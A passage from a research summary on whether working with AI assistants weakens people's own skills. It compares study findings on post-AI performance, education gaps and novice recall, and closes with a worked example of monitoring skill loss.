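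Cruces and colleagues found no such harm. After the writing task, they took the assistant away and asked about the cause of the business problem and other details. Among less educated people, those who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not. But these questions were about a problem people had just worked on, so anyone who remembered the AI's diagnosis could repeat it, whereas Liu and colleagues set new problems. The medical students in the study by He and colleagues also faced new cases and did better after using AI, but their AI was sometimes wrong, so they had to decide whether to believe it.

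Effort seems to matter in the writing task too. Among people who asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who spent more time on the task submitted answers as good as those who spent less, but scored 0.67 standard deviations higher in the follow-up. People again chose how long to spend, so the time itself may not explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues did not compare beginners with skilled people, so their experiments can't show whether a narrower gap lasts. The follow-up by Cruces and colleagues can show this, but only over a few minutes. Without AI, more educated people outperformed less educated people by 0.30 standard deviations. Among people who had just used AI, the gap was 0.20. The reduction of 0.10 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.398).

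In the face-marking study, the groups that had used AI had more videos with low recall after the AI was removed. In the group that had used the high-recall AI, novices accounted for most of these videos. Some novices who keep up with veterans while using AI may therefore fall behind when it is withdrawn.

A loss of skill would matter even to a project that never withdraws its AI, because people need some skill to notice wrong suggestions. Suppose the novices in the first invented example lost some skill and their correction rate fell from 30 to 20 percent. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, their accuracy would drop from 0.82 to 0.80, and the gap between them and the experts would grow from 0.08 to 0.10. A project could watch for this by mixing a few items without suggestions into each person's work and comparing novices' and experts' scores on those items over several months.
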